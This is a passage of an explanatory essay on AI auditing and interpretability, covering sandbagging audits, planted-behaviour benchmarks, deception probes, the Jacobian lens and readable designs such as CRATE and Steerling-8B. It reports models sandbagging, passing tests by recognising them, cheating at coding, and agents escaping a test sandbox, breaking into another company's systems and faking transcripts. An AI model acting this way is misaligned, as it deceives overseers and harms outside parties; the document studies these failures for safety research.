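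The auditors relied mostly on the models' answers, which misled them. They also had deception probes, simple formulas that score a model's internal activity as honest or deceptive. The probes did better, giving persistently high scores to the sandbagger that the auditors cleared. But they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, and did not work on the other sandbagger. The auditors noticed some of these false alarms but had no clean way to correct for them, so they gave the probes little weight.

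Training was the auditors' most effective method. When they trained a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question, it regained its full ability, and they caught it. Later checks showed that the same training would have exposed the other sandbagger too, but the auditors had run out of time. Some honest models also improved after this training, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The auditors reached correct verdicts on two of the five models.

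Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. That seems sensible, since the auditors found sandbagging so hard to detect. The training may work less well on a model that underperforms to further its own aims, because the sandbaggers in the game were trained directly to underperform. The game also had only one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few to give a reliable success rate.

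### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors can test their skills on a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. The researchers chose 14 behaviours to plant, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained four versions of a model with each, for a total of 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

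With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model under study continued as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%, because the altered models often produced false confessions of faults that misled the agent.

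Internal tools helped in some cases. Developers had trained one model to be sceptical of laws on AI, and the agent identified this in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in eight with sparse autoencoders, though two tools that did not look inside the model succeeded in 15. On the models that developers had trained most effectively not to disclose their behaviour, no tool of either kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

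The investigating agent was partly responsible for the poor results. For a model that cheated at programming by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder flagged features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Haiku, a small model, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

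How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones is also uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits without internal tools succeeded much more often on models that readily put their planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Conversation-based audits may therefore have done well partly because the test models readily stated their biases.

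### Audits of released models

In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This is probably the clearest case so far of internal access changing the result of a real audit, and the researchers managed it with only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on in the model. But 8% is not an exact measure of the hidden problem, because subtracting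 a direction can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues call ruling these out a core difficulty.

Anthropic has since made internal evidence a routine part of its audits, and used it to arrive at the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting towards the total. The figure therefore depends on how good the tools and the judge are. cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common awareness of testing really was.

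### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Until recently, auditors could learn a lot by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. A model that can work out a plan internally can leave it out of its written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

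Written reasoning can also be unreliable because a model expects someone to read it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, with about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake or delete the transcripts, believing a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small in scale. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and Henry found no mention of interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's.

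Written reasoning was still valuable in that case. OpenAI says its usual monitoring of reasoning, which was not running, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Internal monitoring is therefore needed more urgently to supplement the monitoring of written reasoning than to replace it. Unlike notes and answers, a model's internal activity can be recorded without the model's cooperation.

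### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's Jacobian lens is one way to read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. It translates the activity at a middle layer of the model into words. If asked "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model can answer "eight" without writing "spider", but it probably represents the idea of a spider along the way. The lens is meant to show such intermediate steps.

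A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the model's later activity would change if a number at the middle layer changed slightly. These slopes vary from one piece of text to another, so the researchers average them over a large number of positions. In outline, the readout is then

word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activity at the chosen layer, J is the average Jacobian for that layer, and W is the table the model already uses to convert its final activity into a score for each possible next word. The top-scoring words show what the activity at that layer tends to make the model say. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the middle layers as if they used the same code as the last one. It was one of the tools that gave little benefit in AuditBench, which did not test the Jacobian lens.

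The average is a weak point because some positions give very noisy slopes. If three positions give slopes of 2.0, 2.2 and −1.5 for the same pair of numbers, the average is 0.9, although two of them are close to 2.1. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activity into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and learns how much to weight each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readouts. In their tests, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

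A list of words doesn't establish what a model is aiming to do. If "harm" appears in the readout, the model may be about to cause harm or about to refuse. A plan that has no convenient word might not appear at all. An investigator can use the lens to decide what to examine next, but would still need to alter the model's internal activity or the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes before reaching a verdict.

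### What a clean result is worth

Even a much better detector would give only limited assurance. Suppose it catches 95% of models with a dangerous hidden aim and wrongly flags 1% of harmless models, and that one model in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 models, ten are dangerous, and the detector catches 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

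A false alarm may cost only a further investigation, whereas a clean result may lead a company to release the model. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the rate of false alarms. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The false-alarm rate is 1% throughout the table. The table also shows what happens if the detector catches only 20% of dangerous models because they differ from the ones its makers tested it on.

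| Dangerous models | Share caught | Alarms that are correct | Dangerous despite a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 9% | 1 in 19,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 1 in 1,240 |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 91% | 1 in 179 |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 69% | 1 in 12 |

When the detector works as claimed, a clean result makes a model roughly 20 times less likely to be dangerous. But how safe the model then is depends heavily on how common dangerous models were to begin with, which nobody knows. If the detector's catch rate fell to 20%, a clean result would barely change the likelihood of danger. The makers might not notice the drop, because it would occur on kinds of models they had never built for testing.

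The 95% detection rate would also be uncertain. If a detector caught 19 of 20 planted models, the standard calculation would put its true rate between about 75% and nearly 100%, and that range applies only to models of the same kind. Running the detector again doesn't help much if it misses the same model for the same reason.

Nanda takes a similar view in "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI", the essay that disputed Amodei's hopes. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." That is slightly too pessimistic if a tool has a good record on a wide range of planted models, since a clean result then deserves some weight, but it seems about right for the tools in AISI's game.

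Companies try to address this problem by combining several kinds of evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four reasons to think it has not missed a severe, pervasive misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground and "very unlikely" overall. Combining the ratings this way is reasonable if the grounds are largely independent, but they may not be, because models that recognise tests could distort both the current results and the record of earlier models. Among the argument's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that awareness of testing is more widespread than it believes.

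The report also argues that if a model did have such a misalignment, monitoring and containment would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So the decision to use a model does not depend only on understanding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", a change the August report also discusses. The stated reason was recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which suggests that a model's conduct still matters more in these decisions than anything researchers have found inside it.

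### Complete understanding or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to improve such partial evidence or aim for something far more complete. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), argues that people can't stop AI progress but can steer it, partly by choosing the order in which they build things. He wants interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

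Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda and colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, so the result can be misleading. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

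The team now chooses practical tasks with a measurable result, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did not beat a direction obtained from a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues accept that such tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a strategic lie.

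Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when it will break again. Someone who understands why an alignment method works is more likely to know whether it will work on a very different future model. Full understanding would help most where a model's behaviour isn't enough evidence, such as when the model may only be pretending to be aligned.

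Gao argues that researchers can measure the success of the ambitious approach by replacing a model's internal activity with what their explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests. Gao sees that as room for progress, though it also shows that the goal is far away.

A critic in the comments on Gao's post doubts that Gao's goal is reachable. The critic argues that AI models absorb much of the world's detail, and no person could hold all of it in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns the answer. If the aim is only a more dependable answer, the critic adds, the work is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic kind. Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that training a model until a detector stops flagging it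 may teach the model to evade the detector, while a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause.

DeepMind's change of course drew the opposite complaint. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that a field that demands results within ten years may never find comparable theories. Others reply that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. History offers plenty of examples for both sides, and the choice probably depends more on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Nanda and colleagues find it plausible enough that this will happen in two to five years that they especially value work that produces results in that time.

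Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. For years it mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. In December 2026 Lindsey announced a shift towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will prioritise monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while doing some basic research on how models think and generalise. The reasons are mostly practical. Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, and incidents such as the one in AISI's test have created demand for explanations of what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

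This leaves fewer people studying whether a method will still work on a model unlike any it has been used on before, the question that matters most for a clean audit result. Gao's best evidence that this question can be answered comes from small circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this by training new models to be simpler inside, and Gao can only guess that the technique will extend to existing models.

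## Language and vision models designed to be readable

Gao's simplified models are one of several attempts to make AI readable from the outset, each with a different kind of built-in structure. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for doing this years before ChatGPT, mostly with much simpler systems in mind.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it agreed with the original in every case, people could use it instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users have no easy way to tell when.

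A simple model that imitates a black box can also match its outputs while using different information. Courts in the United States use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the simple model matched the scores fairly well but used race, which COMPAS did not.

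She would replace COMPAS with a model that people can read in full:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

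share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

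COMPAS is an odd example of a black box, since experts designed it and it is opaque only because its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin has better evidence from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the accuracy of different learning methods varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data. She also worked on problems in medicine, criminal justice and finance and found no high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

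Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that even for these tables, the most accurate models are often large collections of decision trees, which are harder to read than a single tree. Images and text have no such columns. One pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but thinks designers can make vision models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

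Her results therefore don't carry over directly to general AI. A picture or sentence has to be turned into meaningful variables before anyone can write a readable rule about it, and in a general system a trained network usually does this.

### CRATE: a purpose for every layer

One approach is to derive the network's architecture from a mathematical statement of what a good internal representation looks like. Yi Ma's research group did this with CRATE, a "white-box" transformer for images that they introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. If Z is the table of all n tokens, CRATE's layers are meant to increase the "sparse rate reduction":

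R(Z) − R_c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term is the coding rate, roughly the number of bits per token needed to record the tokens to within an error ε. For tokens of length d it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ)

R is large when the tokens point in many different directions. R_c applies the same kind of measure within each of several groups of directions, U₁, U₂ and so on, and adds the results. It is small when the content of each group is compact. The last term counts the nonzero numbers in Z. A high score therefore requires tokens that are varied overall, compact within each group, and made up mostly of zeros.

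With two tokens of two numbers each, ε = 1, and the horizontal and vertical directions as the two groups, the terms are:

| Tokens | R | R_c | R − R_c | Nonzero numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 4 |

The first pair scores badly because the tokens are identical. The other two pairs tie on R − R_c, but each token in the third pair mixes both groups. The count of nonzero numbers breaks the tie in favour of the second pair, which is easier to read.

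Attention comes from trying to make R_c smaller. The designers take a step of gradient descent, but they apply it to the tokens instead of the weights. The exact step requires inverting a large matrix. They approximate the inverse and get, in outline,

new Z ≈ (1 − c) Z + c Σₖ Uₖ (UₖᵀZ) softmax[(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)]

where c sets the size of the step. The expression in square brackets compares every token with every other within group k. The softmax function turns those comparisons into weights that add up to one, and each token then takes in a weighted average of the others. This is attention, with one group of directions for each attention head. An ordinary transformer learns separate tables for what a token looks for, what it offers to others and what it passes on, while CRATE uses the single table Uₖ for all three. A second step makes the tokens sparser and takes the place of the usual MLP.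 The derivation is not exact, since the designers put in softmax as a convenient substitute for part of the formula.

Training still determines the numbers in U and in the table used for the second step. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that each layer of a trained CRATE reduces both the compression measure and the number of active entries, as intended. The longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) reports that CRATE's internal representations have a much clearer meaning than those of ordinary transformers.

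CRATE was less accurate than an ordinary transformer of similar size. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, the largest 2023 version scored 71.3% with about 78 million weights, while an ordinary vision transformer scored 72.4% with 22 million. CRATE's designers made the simplest choices they could and were not trying to compete with the best models. CRATE-α, a 2024 version trained on more images, reached 85.1%, but to achieve this its designers followed the derivation less strictly, for example by using two learned tables in a step where the theory has one.

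The knowledge built into CRATE is very general. It concerns the shape of a good representation and includes nothing about cats, cars or roads, so Sutton would have little reason to object to it. But this generality also makes less of the network readable than the term "white-box" suggests. The designers know what each layer is for, but they have to study the trained network to learn what each group of directions represents. AlphaFold 2's designers were in the same position with their table of amino-acid pairs.

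### A circuit with nine connections

OpenAI's approach is to remove most of a network's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, so training pushes the network to keep each concept in one place.

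The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections and works in two steps. If the code so far is print('hi, the values are, in simplified form:

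| Piece of code | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 |
| (' | 1 | −1 |
| hi | 0 | 0 |

In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head attends to the piece of text where the first neuron is active and copies the second neuron's value there to the end of the text. Here that value is −1, so the model outputs a single quotation mark.

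To check this account, the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they froze the circuit and left the rest alone, the model performed far worse.

The detail in a second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict that the model would make errors on long lists. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in ten pieces of text, for an average of 0.2, and a flat list has one in ten, for an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 pieces, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat one. The model did make this error on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.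 By contrast, researchers learned of KataGo's flaw only after training an attacker.

The researchers chose these three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting some parts that the researchers left out of their description. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over components that also did other things.

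### What sparsity costs

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of dense models that predict code equally well. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits simpler but the model less capable. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and capability. However, the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

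The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is due to immature methods, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones, because of how computing hardware works. They conclude that it won't be feasible to train a leading model this way.

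They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. When they edited the sparse model's representation of the quote type and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. They propose training such a sparse model only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything the ordinary model does. But deception is much harder to define than a quotation mark, and nobody knows whether its circuit would be small.

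The main follow-up work has examined such models more closely instead of making them much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people could explain single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and in a model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that held up, far more than in ordinary models. Such designs are still a small part of the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, gives them about three of its more than one hundred pages.

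### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

The largest language model in this group is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has eight billion weights and produces each word partly through a list of about 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs named before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report from June, describes how the company used language models to tag millions of documents and software to merge the tags into one list. A trained classifier then marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.

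Most of Steerling is an ordinary black-box transformer. Its last layer produces a list of numbers h, which a normal language model would convert directly into a score for each possible next word. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two leave out. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. People can list the concepts that raised a word's score, and turn one down to see the effect. For an answer about putting all of one's savings into a single stock, the highest-ranked concepts included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

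Guide Labs' launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each prediction comes from concepts. The June report gives a figure of about 88%. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much comes from concepts that people named. For example, if named concepts contributed 1 point to a word's score, unnamed concepts 7.8 and the remainder 1.2, concepts would account for 88% of the score, but named concepts for only 10%.

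People can often work out what an unnamed concept means. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. But labeling concepts this way is post-hoc interpretability, with the same risk that a label is plausible but wrong.

The remainder also weakens the idea that concepts constrain the model. By definition it contains everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original h. Only training pushes the model to use the concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design, two months before the launch, that rebuilt h from concepts alone. When Guide Labs tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off at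 about 31% instead of 36%, so the company kept the remainder.

### A fixed price for readability?

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small overhead that does not grow as models get larger. For the June report, Guide Labs trained a range of models with and without the concept module. The module only slightly changed the performance reached with a given amount of computation. It accounts for about 4% of Steerling's weights, and the share would be smaller in a larger model. The company's measures of readability also improved as models grew, which contradicts the common worry that larger models must be harder to understand.

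However, the direct comparisons stop at around 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B needed several hundred times more. Guide Labs compared the full model with other developers' models, which had different training data. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, against 48.2% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. All three used more computation than Steerling, so its results are respectable, but those models date from 2023 and 2024. Steerling used less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations that Trask gives for a current model. The disadvantage of the readable design may well stay fixed as models grow, but nobody has tested this anywhere near the scale of today's leading systems.

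Readable concepts did not guarantee control over the model. Near the end of the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal activity. About a third of the concepts never switched on, however strongly the researchers steered, and the quality of the text fell. Steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on a measure that combines text quality with how clearly the concept appears, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the steering score to 1.15.

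Turning a concept down can also have side effects. When the researchers subtracted the direction for a concept about publishing, words such as "Penguin" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They had to change the method so that it only lowered scores. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using such edits for safety, by tracing a harmful answer to the concepts behind it and suppressing them. One of its examples is a request for instructions to make explosives.

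### What an innocent label can hide

The main objection to named concepts is that a concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage. The June report gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that contains hidden information about gender. In Steerling, the direction for such a concept might raise the scores of "team" and "match", and also of "he", but someone checking for gender bias would see only "sports" on the list.

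An accurate label does not always prevent this. "Prior offences" in Rudin's list is accurate, but it still carries some information about race because the two are correlated in the data. Readers can at least see that the rule uses prior offences and argue about whether it should. Leakage is worse because the label itself is incomplete.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that Guide Labs used "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals people use to inspect it. The post warns that this training could teach the model to look interpretable while the listed concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this concern, because each concept's contribution is one of the numbers that add up to a word's score, so the effect is real. But the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts are labeled correctly.

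To keep the labels accurate, Guide Labs penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts. During the main training run, it also often replaced the model's own estimates of which named concepts were present with the correct labels, so that the estimates had less opportunity to carry other information. In a smaller model, a judge rated the match between concepts and their names at about 3.7 out of 5 when the company made these replacements at least half the time, but only about 2.6 when it phased them out. This suggests that training does encourage leakage and that the replacements help reduce it. After the full model had later learned to rely entirely on its own estimates, the match still scored 3.77.

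None of these steps rules out leakage. The judge, a language model, used only the words each concept promotes most, so it could miss a weaker secondary meaning. The penalty discourages overlap between the unnamed and named concepts, but a named concept can still carry extra information. The original labels are imperfect too. When people saw only the words most typical of a concept, they found a recognisable idea 55% of the time and noise 17% of the time. They did rate the company's labels slightly above those written by other people.

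OpenAI's sparse models have few connections, which makes it easier to check their components for hidden uses. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. Any other function of these components would have to go through the remaining 32, which a person could examine one by one. An ordinary network would have far too many connections to check this way.

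A larger limitation of Steerling is that its concepts describe only the last step of its computation. They show which topics favoured a word, but the layers that activated those topics are as opaque as in any other model. The June report acknowledges this and claims only to answer particular questions about an output. If Mythos 5 had been built this way, its list of concepts during the July attack might have included "software security" and "persuasion", but so could the list for an honest request to a maintainer. The decision to deceive might have occurred in earlier layers, which the list does not cover.

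### Changing the hardware

Seet and colleagues trace the problem to the hardware that runs AI. Graphics chips exchange large amounts of data quickly, which favours networks where everything connects to everything else. If communication between parts were slow and limited, designers would have to use more localised models, in which each part does more by itself and depends on few others. The researchers expect such models to be easier to read.

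They argue by analogy with models for tabular data, such as the generalised additive model:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve for one input, so anyone can plot how an input such as age affects the prediction. The model can't represent a case where age matters only for people with a certain illness, unless its designers add a term for that pair of inputs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so adding terms for them all soon makes the model unmanageable to compute and to read. Seet and colleagues would allow such terms but penalize the model for each one during training, much as Rudin's search penalizes each rule.

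The researchers did not build or test a model, and none of the hardware they survey is ready. Analogue electronics exist, but the researchers think each part would do too little for analogue designs to differ much from today's. Brain-like devices that work with charged particles are hard to design because they are hard to simulate accurately. The researchers consider a computer made of moving molecules the most promising option, but nobody can manufacture one yet.

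The closest evidence is a software study by Liu and colleagues, which Seet and colleagues cite. Penalising long connections in ordinary networks made them more readable with only a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks. The brain is a less encouraging example because it is still very hard to understand despite being local and slow to communicate. Seet and colleagues attribute this to neurons computing functions that human mathematics describes poorly. That explanation seems to count against their plan too, since giving each part more to do could just move the opacity from the connections into the parts.

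They also assume that large, densely connected networks inevitably mix unrelated features in the same neurons. Cammarata's repaired InceptionV1 makes that less certain, because it became readable through ordinary engineering improvements.

### How much each design makes readable

The costs of these designs are hard to compare because people can read such different things in each.

| Design | What the designers built in | What people can read | Cost | Largest test |
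|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | a limit on the number of rules | the whole decision | little or none | tables of data |
| CRATE | a definition of a good representation | the purpose of each layer | some accuracy at a given size | image recognition |
| Weight-sparse transformer | a limit on connections | small circuits, in full | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | simple Python tasks |
| Steerling-8B | 33,000 named concepts | which concepts favoured each word | small in tests with and without concepts | 8 billion weights |
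| Localised hardware | a limit on communication | unknown | unknown | none |

One of the language models takes little compute to make readable, but only its last step is readable. People can follow another connection by connection, but it takes an enormous amount of compute. AXIOM was both readable and efficient, but only in very simple games. So far nobody has built a model that is capable, efficient and readable throughout, though these are early designs and researchers have spent far less effort on them than on ordinary networks.

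Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would currently have no effect on general-purpose agents, because no interpretable alternative is equally good. Her weaker proposal would be easier to apply. It would require companies that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task, so others could judge whether the extra performance is worth the loss of understanding.

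## A hand-written learning algorithm: whether it would stay understandable

The designers of readable networks constrain the architecture but still let training set the weights. A more radical proposal is to discover the principles of intelligence and write them as a program whose authors understand every line. The program would still learn about the world, but by a method that people had chosen and could reason about. Nobody has written such a program, so the case for and against it rests on arguments and a theorem from 2006.

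### What its supporters want to write

The best-known supporter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study the risks of advanced AI. His 2007 parable *Artificial Addition* describes people who can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums that experts typed in for numbers up to 100, and return an error for 200 + 200. Commentators propose storing more facts, letting the machine read the web, evolving it, or training a neural network to add without anyone knowing how it does so. None of them tries to work out what addition is. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were making the same mistake.

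The parable was a poor forecast of what machine learning could do. MinibearRex's 2012 summary of Yudkowsky's later post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* drew the objection that people can build things they don't understand, and routinely do so with machine learning. Language models have since proved the objection right by doing much of what Yudkowsky mocks in the parable. The parable works better as a warning about reliability. Someone who has trained a network on sums up to 100 has to test whether it can add 200 and 200, whereas anyone who knows the rule for addition already knows that it applies.

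In *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), Nate Soares makes the safety case using an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who ran an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design avoided the capacitors that human engineers rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation without radio waves would never have exposed that design's weakness. Soares concludes that testing a superintelligent system is essential but not enough, and that its builders also need to know why its search should produce only acceptable results.

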